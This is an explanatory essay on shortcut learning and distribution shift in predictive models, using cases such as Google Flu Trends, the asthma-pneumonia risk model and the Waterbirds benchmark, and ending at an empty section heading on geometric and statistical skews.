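# Why Predictive Models Fail When Spurious Correlations Break

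## What a fitted model learns and what its test score promises

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a model that used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. For the 2007–08 flu season, which was not used to fit the model, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with official figures across nine regions, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the national correlation was 0.29 during the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

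A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a new case to estimate an unknown one, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether an applicant will do well in a job. The rule can rely on features that merely happened to accompany the right answer in the past cases, and it scores well as long as they continue to do so. Researchers call such a feature spurious, meaning roughly that its relation to the answer can change while the task stays the same, and they call a decision rule that relies on one a shortcut. A model that uses a shortcut can still score well because of what the fitting procedure optimizes and what a test score measures.

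### Fitting a function to past cases

A model is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The input x is a list of features, such as age, blood pressure, or the brightness of each pixel in a scan, and the output f(x) is a prediction of the answer y. The simplest models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A neural network chains many such sums together, with a simple nonlinear step between them, and may have billions of weights.

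Choosing the weights requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A loss function supplies it by putting a cost on every pair of prediction and true answer; the plainest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What a modeller would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over every case the source could produce:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, because nobody knows the probability distribution P(X, Y) that generates the cases. The substitute is the average loss over the n training cases actually in hand:

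R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimization means picking the function with the lowest average loss on the training cases, and ordinary training is a version of it. A program takes one training case or a small batch, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves it slightly, and repeats this many times.

Training minimizes the average loss, which does not depend on why a feature correlates with the answer. If searches about bronchitis rise and fall with the flu every winter, training gives them weight because doing so lowers the loss.

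### Scores on held-out data

A low average loss on the training cases is little evidence that a model will predict new cases well. A program that stores every training case and looks up its answer has a training loss of zero but cannot predict a new case. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains that the standard theorems about averages settling near their true values do not hold for a score on the training data. Fitting uses those cases to choose the function, so they cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

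Modellers therefore split their data, fit the model on one part and score it on the other. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes machine learning as depending on this one trick.

Accuracy, the share of held-out cases the model gets right, is the most familiar score. It makes a model look better than it is when one answer is rare. If 2 patients in 100 have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 98 percent accurate. Medical studies more often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen negative one. With 10 sick patients and 90 healthy ones there are 900 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means the model scores the sick patient higher in 810 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

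AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a model catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises scepticism about any single number drawn from this curve, and shows two curves with the same AUC. If false alarms must stay below 10 percent of the negatives, one model can catch up to 80 percent of the positives and the other only 50 percent.

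### The guarantee and its premise

The promise behind a held-out score has an exact form. Let e be the model's true error rate on some source of cases and ê the error rate measured on n test cases that come independently from that source. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for any margin t,

P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 18,400 cases, enough to be 95 percent sure that the measured error lies within 0.01 of the true one. If only errors in one direction matter, the factor of 2 drops out and about 15,000 cases are enough, the figure in 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation*. The formula does not depend on the number of weights in the model or on anything else about how the model works. That makes the test far more usable than guarantees worked out before any testing, which for deep neural networks would require perhaps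 trillions of training examples, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*.

The guarantee has two conditions, which lecture slides from ISTA (2018), an Austrian research institute, set out: the test cases must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the choice of model must not have depended on them. Years of competition on the same public test set wear away the second condition, and Hardt warns that researchers may end up with models that exploit quirks of a benchmark. A broken correlation violates the first. Call the source of the training and test data P, and the source of the cases met in use Q. Then

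(error under Q) − (measured error) = [(error under Q) − (error under P)] + [(error under P) − (measured error)]

The second bracket shrinks as n grows, by Hoeffding's inequality, but the first does not depend on n. Ten million more test cases from P would determine the model's in-distribution accuracy (its accuracy on new cases from the same source) to several decimal places, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about its out-of-distribution accuracy.

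Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe a student project in which a classifier sorted microscope images of biopsy tissue into healthy and diseased. It did extremely well in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly splits the data into training and test sets, but failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the two groups in separate batches, with the healthy samples lit from the left and the diseased ones from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the direction of the light. This rule also worked on the held-out images because they all came from the same two batches. The notes conclude that cross-validation within one data set cannot detect a shift, and that detecting one requires comparing different data sets.

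### Overfitting is a different failure

This kind of failure is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two, and it needs a different remedy. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, so it does badly on new cases from the same source. A held-out test exposes the problem, and more training data from that source usually helps. The biopsy classifier passed its held-out tests because the link between lighting and disease was a real pattern in those two batches, not a chance result of sampling. A larger sample from the same batches would have made the link look more reliable.

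Google Flu Trends is a less clear-cut case. Its builders chose queries from 50 million candidates by how well they tracked the official flu figures. With so many candidates, some could match past winters purely by coincidence, but such a match would have no reason to continue into the next winter. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, report that the model did about as well on the held-out season as on the seasons it was fitted to, which they took as a sign that it was not overfitting. But the held-out season was another ordinary flu season, so any query that rises in winter along with the flu, for whatever reason, would pass the test.

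Queries about complications of influenza, such as pneumonia, or the symptoms of those complications made up 48 percent of the model's search volume, compared with 8 percent for queries about the symptoms of flu. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than the model's learned relationship between searches and illness would imply, while the query "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures closely. Cook and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. The virus also arrived in spring, when people may word their searches differently, and the official figures may have changed because worried people went to the doctor with milder illness.

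Their paper also shows how scores can mislead. In the second wave the original model's correlation recovered to 0.916, yet its typical error was nearly four times its pre-pandemic level. Correlation measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one sits far below the other. Google's updated model reached 0.945 on the first wave, but its training data included that wave, so the score doesn't show how well the model would have done at the time.

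### The kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P, the process that generates the training data, and Q, the process that generates the cases the model is used on. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, so the inputs look different but any given input still has the same right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. A model that had P(Y|X) right everywhere would not suffer. Most models have it approximately right where training cases were plentiful but can be wrong elsewhere, just as a straight line that fits one stretch of a curve is wrong for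 another. If some training cases resemble the new ones, giving them extra weight can compensate.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer but look the same in those who have it. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. If half the patients are sick, 90 percent of those flagged have the disease, but if 1 in 100 is sick, only about 8 percent do. The test's AUC is the same in both cases, because it compares sick with healthy patients and does not depend on how many there are of each.

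A change in P(Y|X) itself, where the same input now calls for a different answer, is called concept shift or concept drift. The Carnegie Mellon University notes cite Google Flu Trends as an outstanding example, because the number of people with flu behind a given volume of searches changed. It changed more than once. By 2013 the model was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes partly to Google's changes to its search product. Acting on a model's predictions can also cause concept shift. In a hypothetical example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender discovers that applicants in Oxfords repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

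Concept shift is also the hardest of these to notice. In the extreme case that the same chapter describes, the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same while every label flips, so detecting the change requires new labels. Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, it is impossible to learn a classifier that works under both.

Which type of shift a broken correlation counts as depends on the model's inputs. The biopsy images showed the tissue as well as the lighting, and a pathologist would presumably give a slide the same diagnosis under either lamp, so P(Y|X) stayed the same. New images could pair diseased tissue with light from the left, a combination absent from the training data, which is covariate shift. Google Flu Trends had only search counts as input, and P(Y|X) changed because the relation between those counts and flu levels changed.

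### What Pearl meant by curve fitting

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His complaint was about the kind of question a fitted curve can answer.

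In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level, association, covers what seeing one thing tells us about another, written P(y|x), such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone set x to a value, written P(y|do(x)), such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price. The highest level, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. Data from one level are not enough to answer questions on a higher one. For example, sales records from ordinary weeks do not show how customers would respond to a doubled price, no matter how many weeks they cover.

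Some researchers objected that curve fitting maximizes fit, whereas deep learning is designed to avoid overfitting. Pearl answered that the choice of objective makes no difference, because a system that optimizes some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data stays on the first level, association. A held-out test stays on that level too, since it checks an association against more observations of the same sort.

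*Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the gap with a toy population. Half the people exercise, and none of them are overweight or get heart disease. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. Since no overweight people exercise, their rate of heart disease is 1/3, and a model that predicts 1/3 for them is correct. If something then made everybody overweight without changing their exercise habits, the rate among overweight people would drop to 1/6, and the model's prediction would be twice the true rate.

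Pearl's complaint applies to distribution shift because P often turns into Q through an intervention, whether by a policymaker, a competitor or a virus. He argues that associations alone cannot identify which mechanisms a change has affected and which it has left intact. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also connects causal models to generalization beyond the training distribution. But *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability is enough, without a separate causal calculus.

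Pearl has since revised part of his argument. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had not considered that training data could be text, which can contain other people's knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals. He said the restrictions between his levels no longer hold for a system trained on such text. He still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. It is an open question whether "curve fitting" fairly describes the systems that have followed it.

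## What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it reflects no causal link between them and comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the moon. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so its correlations with them are causal. Air quality might also follow the moon's phase in a small sample, but only by coincidence, and the correlation would disappear in a new sample. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both, although neither affects the other.

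This definition does not match the failures that concern people who build predictive models. It includes chance patterns, which cause overfitting rather than the kind of failure seen with the biopsy images. A model that relies on a non-causal correlation will not necessarily fail, either. As Bell and Wang note, a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night, and there is little reason to expect that model to stop working.

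### How researchers use the word

Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers to find out what machine learning researchers mean by the term. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, kept the 49 relevant ones from a random 200 of the 713 results, and added 16 frequently cited works. Researchers often defined the term loosely and seldom relied on causation. They objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalize to new data, a human would not use it, or it was harmful.

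Relevance depends heavily on how the task is set up. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, one photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish is labelled only "tench". The person counts as irrelevant because the list of 1,000 labels includes "tench" but not "angler". Using the same cues as humans is also a questionable standard when the goal is to outperform them. A model meant to detect cancers that radiologists miss may need cues that no radiologist uses.

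The harm that comes from relying on a correlation is a serious objection to using it, but a separate issue from whether it is spurious. Online comments that mention certain minority groups are more likely to be abusive, because those groups attract a lot of abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable. A filter that relies on it will still flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay", which is unfair to the people who wrote them and would be just as unfair if the correlation never broke. In CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, women make up 95 percent of the people with blond hair, so models that classify hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

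The objection about generalization comes closest to explaining why models fail, but it is incomplete. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious.

### The invariance criterion

A more exact definition starts from a list of settings. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, call each setting an environment. It could be a hospital, a hiring year or an experimental condition. Let E be the set of environments under consideration, S a set of features, and X_S their values. Then S is stable over E if

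P_e(Y | X_S) = P_f(Y | X_S) for every pair of environments e and f in E

This means that once someone knows the features in S, learning which environment a case came from gives no further information about the answer. The features themselves may still be common in one environment and rare in another.

Peters and colleagues use this criterion to search for causes. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, the relation between S and Y stays the same across environments as long as nothing interferes with Y itself or with a hidden variable that affects it. Their method therefore tests every set of features, rejects the sets whose relation to Y differs between environments, and keeps only the features that appear in every remaining set. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, the chance that the final list includes a feature that is not a cause is at most 5 percent.

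Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. One gene's activity varied more when the biologists had disabled other genes than when they had not. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a significant difference. The second gene therefore qualified as a possible cause of the first gene's activity, although failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none.

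The method identifies no causes from a single environment because there is nothing to compare. Adding environments can only reduce the number of sets of features that pass, so a feature that is stable across ten hospitals can turn out to be unstable when an eleventh is added.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on which changes one has in mind. Cows usually appear on grass in photographs and camels on sand, so a classifier can learn to tell the animals apart by the background. Grass could be a stable feature for a classifier used with a camera that will always be pointed at the same pastures, but it is a spurious one for a classifier in a phone app that people may use on a beach, even if both learned from the same photographs.

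Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder," which is true of the choice of environments. Once the environments are specified, whether P(Y | X_S) is the same in each is a matter of fact, though the available data may not settle it.

### Causal structures that produce spurious features

The simplest structure is a common cause:

feature ← common cause → answer

Winter brings both flu and searches about bronchitis, so the two are correlated, but that correlation can break when flu arrives in another season. Similarly, if a hospital marks its X-ray images in its own way and treats an unusually large share of pneumonia patients, its markings can become correlated with pneumonia.

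Selection into the data can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the wider population:

feature → inclusion in the data ← answer

Suppose one pneumonia patient in five is severely ill, regardless of whether they have asthma, and a hospital admits all the severely ill patients and all those with asthma. Every pneumonia inpatient without asthma is severely ill, compared with only one in five of those with asthma. Asthma therefore predicts milder pneumonia in the hospital's records, even though it is unrelated to severity among pneumonia patients as a whole.

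The people who assemble a data set can produce a similar effect by accident. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) studies models that distinguish real speech from computer-generated speech. In one training collection from 2019, only six systems had produced all the fake recordings, and they left distinctive stretches of silence in them. Silence separated real from fake recordings well in that collection, but hardly at all in the test data of a later one, whose organizers had trimmed the silences.

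A feature can also be a consequence of the answer:

answer → feature

A doctor who diagnoses a collapsed lung may insert a chest drain, which shows up in later X-rays. A model can use the drain to recognize patients who have already been diagnosed, but this does not help it detect collapsed lungs in untreated patients. The correlation between drains and collapsed lungs changes whenever doctors change how they treat the condition, even if the disease stays the same.

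### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11 percent of whom died. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent died.

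One of the methods produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's data sets, this method learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing closely and may seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

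Two paths therefore lead from asthma to the outcome:

asthma → greater danger from pneumonia → death

asthma → faster and more intensive care → survival

The doctors judged that, in the hospital data, the effect of the care outweighed the effect of the disease. The researchers could not check this because none of the 46 facts they had about each patient recorded the treatment. Selection may also have contributed to the correlation, since the data covered only people admitted to a hospital.

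The model's prediction was correct as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients as usual, and became dangerous only if someone used it to decide who should go home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home, while for other patients the figures are 11 and 12 percent. A model trained on hospital records would rank the asthma patients as the safest to send home, but sending them home would quadruple their risk of death. A held-out test on patients from the same hospitals would confirm the 5 percent figure. In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

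Cooper and colleagues wrote that their approach assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, made the same point about the rule-learning program. It was supposed to recommend "outpatient therapy" or "admit", but they relabelled its outputs "low risk" and "high risk" because it had actually learned to predict deaths among inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues considered that unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead randomizing which doctors had access to the model.

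The definition of spurious as non-causal fits this case poorly, because the correlation had a causal explanation. Asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. Comparing the 78 hospitals might not have exposed the problem. If all of them rushed asthma patients into intensive care, asthma could have had the same relation to survival in every one. The relation would change once doctors followed the model's advice, but that environment did not exist yet. The guarantee from Peters and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires the complete set of direct causes and the data did not include the treatment.

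The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. With logistic regression, they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

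Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the 14,199 cases with a newer kind of model that graphs each feature's contribution. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation as for asthma but had not confirmed it. Predicted risk was also lower when the record had no result for a blood test of kidney function, which suggested that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, a missing result would no longer indicate that a patient had looked healthy.

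Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the asthma term by deleting it from the fitted model or by having an expert redraw its graph. Caruana advises against removing such features from the data before training, presumably because the model could use related features instead.

Changing the outcome that a model predicts can also help. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients, including people treated at home. Its bad outcomes were death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. A patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure therefore no longer looked low-risk, but a patient whose early treatment prevented respiratory failure still did.

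Caruana also notes that the original prediction would suit an insurer that wants to estimate how many patients will die under existing care. For that purpose, raising the predicted risk for patients with asthma would make the model worse.

### Symptoms and cues that never break

Diagnosis relies on symptoms, which are effects of a disease, so the guarantee for direct causes does not cover them. A symptom alone can fail the invariance test under label shift, when the disease becomes more or less common.

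Symptoms can still be a good basis for diagnosis when a disease becomes more or less common. If sick and healthy people each have the symptom as often as before, a doctor can adjust for the new prevalence. Adding another feature can sometimes correct for the change too. Suppose an outbreak makes a disease more common only because more people have been near an infected person. The probability that someone with a fever has the disease rises, but the probability for someone with both a fever and known exposure may stay the same.

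A change in the symptom itself is harder to correct for. If many patients start taking fever-reducing medicine before they see a doctor, a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence of health. Correcting for prevalence will not fix this, because the relation between the disease and the symptom has changed.

The brightness of the night is a different case, since it neither causes the tides nor results from them. Someone who uses it only to predict the tides is not making an error, because the relation between the two depends on the positions of the sun, the moon and the Earth. Rubio and colleagues might seem to imply that relying on such a cue is a mistake even if it never fails. They argue that a drop in accuracy is a symptom of a shortcut but doesn't define one, so a speech detector that relies on silence has a shortcut even while its scores are high. This view is sensible for silence, because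 that pattern came from how people built a data set, and anyone who built another could change it.

Tides are higher around a full moon, but it would be a mistake to floodlight a harbour to raise the water. Sending asthma patients home because they rarely die in hospital is a less obvious version of the same mistake, since hospital care may be the reason they survive.

It is also hard to know in advance that a cue's correlation with the outcome will never break. Data from past environments can show only that it has not broken so far. People trust the link between moonlight and tides because they know what produces it, but they rarely have such a good explanation for why the features in a fitted model predict the outcome.

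## How a model comes to rely on a spurious feature, and when that becomes failure

A model can give weight to a spurious feature without making a mistake because of it. A model that follows a shortcut can even do better in deployment than one that ignores the spurious feature. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, uses a two-feature model to work out when each happens.

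### A model with two features

The answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both features are also +1 or −1, and a feature is right when it matches the answer. The stable feature is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every environment. The spurious feature is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and ρ varies between environments. A value of 1 for γ or ρ means the feature is always right, 0 means it is no better than a coin toss, and −1 means it is always wrong. Each feature is right or wrong independently of the other.

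The model's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the two features. If both weights are positive, the feature with the larger weight determines the prediction whenever the features disagree.

Li's example sets γ at 0.55 and ρ at 0.80 in training, so the stable feature is right 77.5 percent of the time and the spurious one 90 percent. They disagree in 28 percent of the training cases, and the spurious feature is right in 72 percent of those. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights learns to follow the spurious feature in these disagreements whenever ρ in training is greater than γ. The stable feature keeps some weight, but too little to change any prediction.

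Training has succeeded here, since no rule based on these two features can score above 90 percent on this source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for models with many features: relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss on new cases from the training source. More data makes reliance on the shortcut more certain. If a program picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors, Li's bound implies that 384 cases are enough to be 95 percent sure that it picks the shortcut.

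Pooling data from several environments does not prevent a model from relying on a spurious feature. If ρ is 0.90 in one hospital and 0.70 in another of the same size, ordinary training on the combined records depends only on the average, 0.80. Pooling discards the difference between the hospitals, which is evidence that the feature is unstable.

What happens next depends on ρ in the place where people use the model:

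| Setting | ρ | Accuracy of the shortcut | Accuracy of the stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Use, correlation slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Use, correlation much weaker | 0.40 | 70% | 77.5% |
| Use, correlation reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

Li simulated the values 0.70 and −0.30, and the row for 0.40 is calculated with the same formula. At 0.70 the correlation has weakened and the shortcut has lost five points of accuracy, but it still predicts better than the stable rule. At −0.30 the shortcut is less accurate than guessing.

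The example separates three claims that people often conflate. Attraction means training gives the spurious feature some positive weight, which happens whenever ρ in training is above zero. Switching means the spurious feature gets the larger weight and determines every answer, which requires ρ in training to be greater than γ. Failure means the shortcut performs worse in use than the stable rule would have, which also requires ρ in use to be less than γ. Training data can provide evidence of attraction and switching, but failure also depends on ρ in use, which the training data do not contain.

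Attraction without switching is easiest to see when the stable feature is always right (γ = 1). If the model starts with no weight on the spurious feature, adding a little makes it more confident when the two features agree and less confident when they conflict. Because they agree more often, this lowers the average loss, so training adds the weight. But Li proves that, with a penalty on large weights, the spurious feature's weight always stays below the stable feature's. If the weights are 2 and 1, for instance, the right answer's score is 3 when the features agree and 1 when they conflict. Both scores are positive, so the model makes no errors in any environment.

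### Conflict cases and worst-group accuracy

A single accuracy figure hides how differently the two rules behave. Call a case agreeing if the spurious feature points to the right answer, and a conflict case if it points to the wrong one. If c is the share of conflict cases, then

accuracy = (1 − c) × (accuracy on agreeing cases) + c × (accuracy on conflict cases)

The shortcut gets every agreeing case right and every conflict case wrong. Conflict cases make up 10 percent of Li's training data, so the shortcut is 90 percent accurate there. When ρ is −0.30, they make up 65 percent of cases, and its accuracy falls to 35 percent. Only the mix of cases has changed, not the shortcut's accuracy within each group. The stable rule is 77.5 percent accurate in both groups, so the mix doesn't affect its overall accuracy.

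Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. It is 0 percent for the shortcut and 77.5 percent for the stable rule, although the shortcut had the higher average accuracy in training. Because an average cannot be lower than its lowest component, changing the mix of groups cannot push a model's overall accuracy below its worst-group accuracy. This holds only if the cases within each group stay the same.

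Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds benchmark to measure worst-group accuracy in images (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They combined photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear on the matching background. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land.

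Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet50, a standard image network, and continued its training on these images in the ordinary way. The trained network classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent on the worst group. The same procedure on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, gave 94.8 percent on average and 41.1 percent on the worst group.

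*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill et al., 2024) notes that some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. The test set of 5,794 images also has a different balance of groups from the training set, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out, so researchers weight the groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan et al., 2021) found that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the images.

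*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the existing training methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after a moderate change in which species made up the minority group.

Even so, the gap between 97.3 and 60.0 percent needs explaining. Whether a bird is a waterbird depends on its species, which should be recognizable from its appearance on any background. This resembles Li's case in which the stable feature always predicts the label correctly, and there, reliance on the spurious feature caused no errors. Real networks differ from Li's model in several ways, which researchers have tried to isolate one at a time.

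### Simplicity bias

Some features are easier to learn than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. If one class always has high values and the other low values, one piece is enough to separate them. If the classes alternate in five bands, it takes four pieces.

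Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling one feature's values among the test cases, which broke its link with the answer, and checking whether the network's predictions got worse. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four well-known types of network learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs, but shuffling the digits made the outputs useless. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of these networks could reach 95.4 percent accuracy from photographs alone.

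A more demanding test used artificial data in which a simple feature could give at most 95 percent accuracy, while each of several complex features could give 100 percent. Small networks scored about 95 percent, and fell to 50 percent when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, networks of the same sizes used the complex features and reached 100 percent. The original networks had therefore relied on the simple feature even though it was the worse predictor, whereas in Li's model, training leads to reliance on the shortcut because it is the better predictor.

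Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a similar problem. Its simple feature has one class on each side of zero, so increasing that feature's weight immediately reduces the loss. The complex feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Increasing its weight lowers the loss on one side and raises it on the other, so early in training the overall reduction is small. By the time the network has learned the task from the simple feature, the weights on the complex one have hardly moved.

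Applying these experiments to real failures relies on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for a background of water or sand, which has a distinctive colour. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the earlier experiments used partly artificial data because researchers had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

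### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first, but it does not fully explain why the network fails to learn the others later, even with many training steps left. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one possible reason, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

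Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss. For a case with two possible answers, this loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. The case's contribution to each weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is about 0. Suppose the network then learns a fast feature, such as the background, which raises m to 5 in most cases. The value for each of those cases drops to 0.007, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Those cases also contain the slower feature, such as the shape of the bird, but the network now learns almost nothing about it from them. Only the conflict cases, where the background suggests the wrong answer, still contribute much, and there are few of them.

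Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as what happens when strengthening one feature reduces the trained model's response to another. They prove that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and training couples them.

One illustration of the problem is a network trained on a book of chess games in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network can fit the book perfectly by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is close to zero, so almost nothing drives further learning, even though the book contains everything it needs to learn chess.

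One of their experiments uses coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour matches the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training and 10 percent of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1 percent accuracy on the training data and 23.7 percent on the test. This is weak evidence for starvation. A quarter of the labels in the data set are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could give at most 75 percent accuracy, while colour gave about 85 percent in training. Li's model predicts a switch to colour under those conditions even without starvation.

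CelebA is better evidence, since hair colour is usually visible in the photograph. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images, and an ordinary network classified only 40.35 percent of them correctly in the test. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty meant to stop strong features from starving weak ones, accuracy on blond men rose to 83.24 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.61 to 91.64 percent. The training images therefore contained information about blond men that ordinary training had failed to use. Starvation can be partial, though. Retraining only a network's last layer can sometimes restore much of its accuracy on conflict cases, so in those cases the earlier layers must have learned something about the stable feature.

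Starvation can also be useful. When the strongest features remain reliable after deployment, it keeps a network from learning weaker ones that might only reflect chance patterns in the sample. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains why large networks overfit less than their size would suggest.

### Geometric and statistical skews

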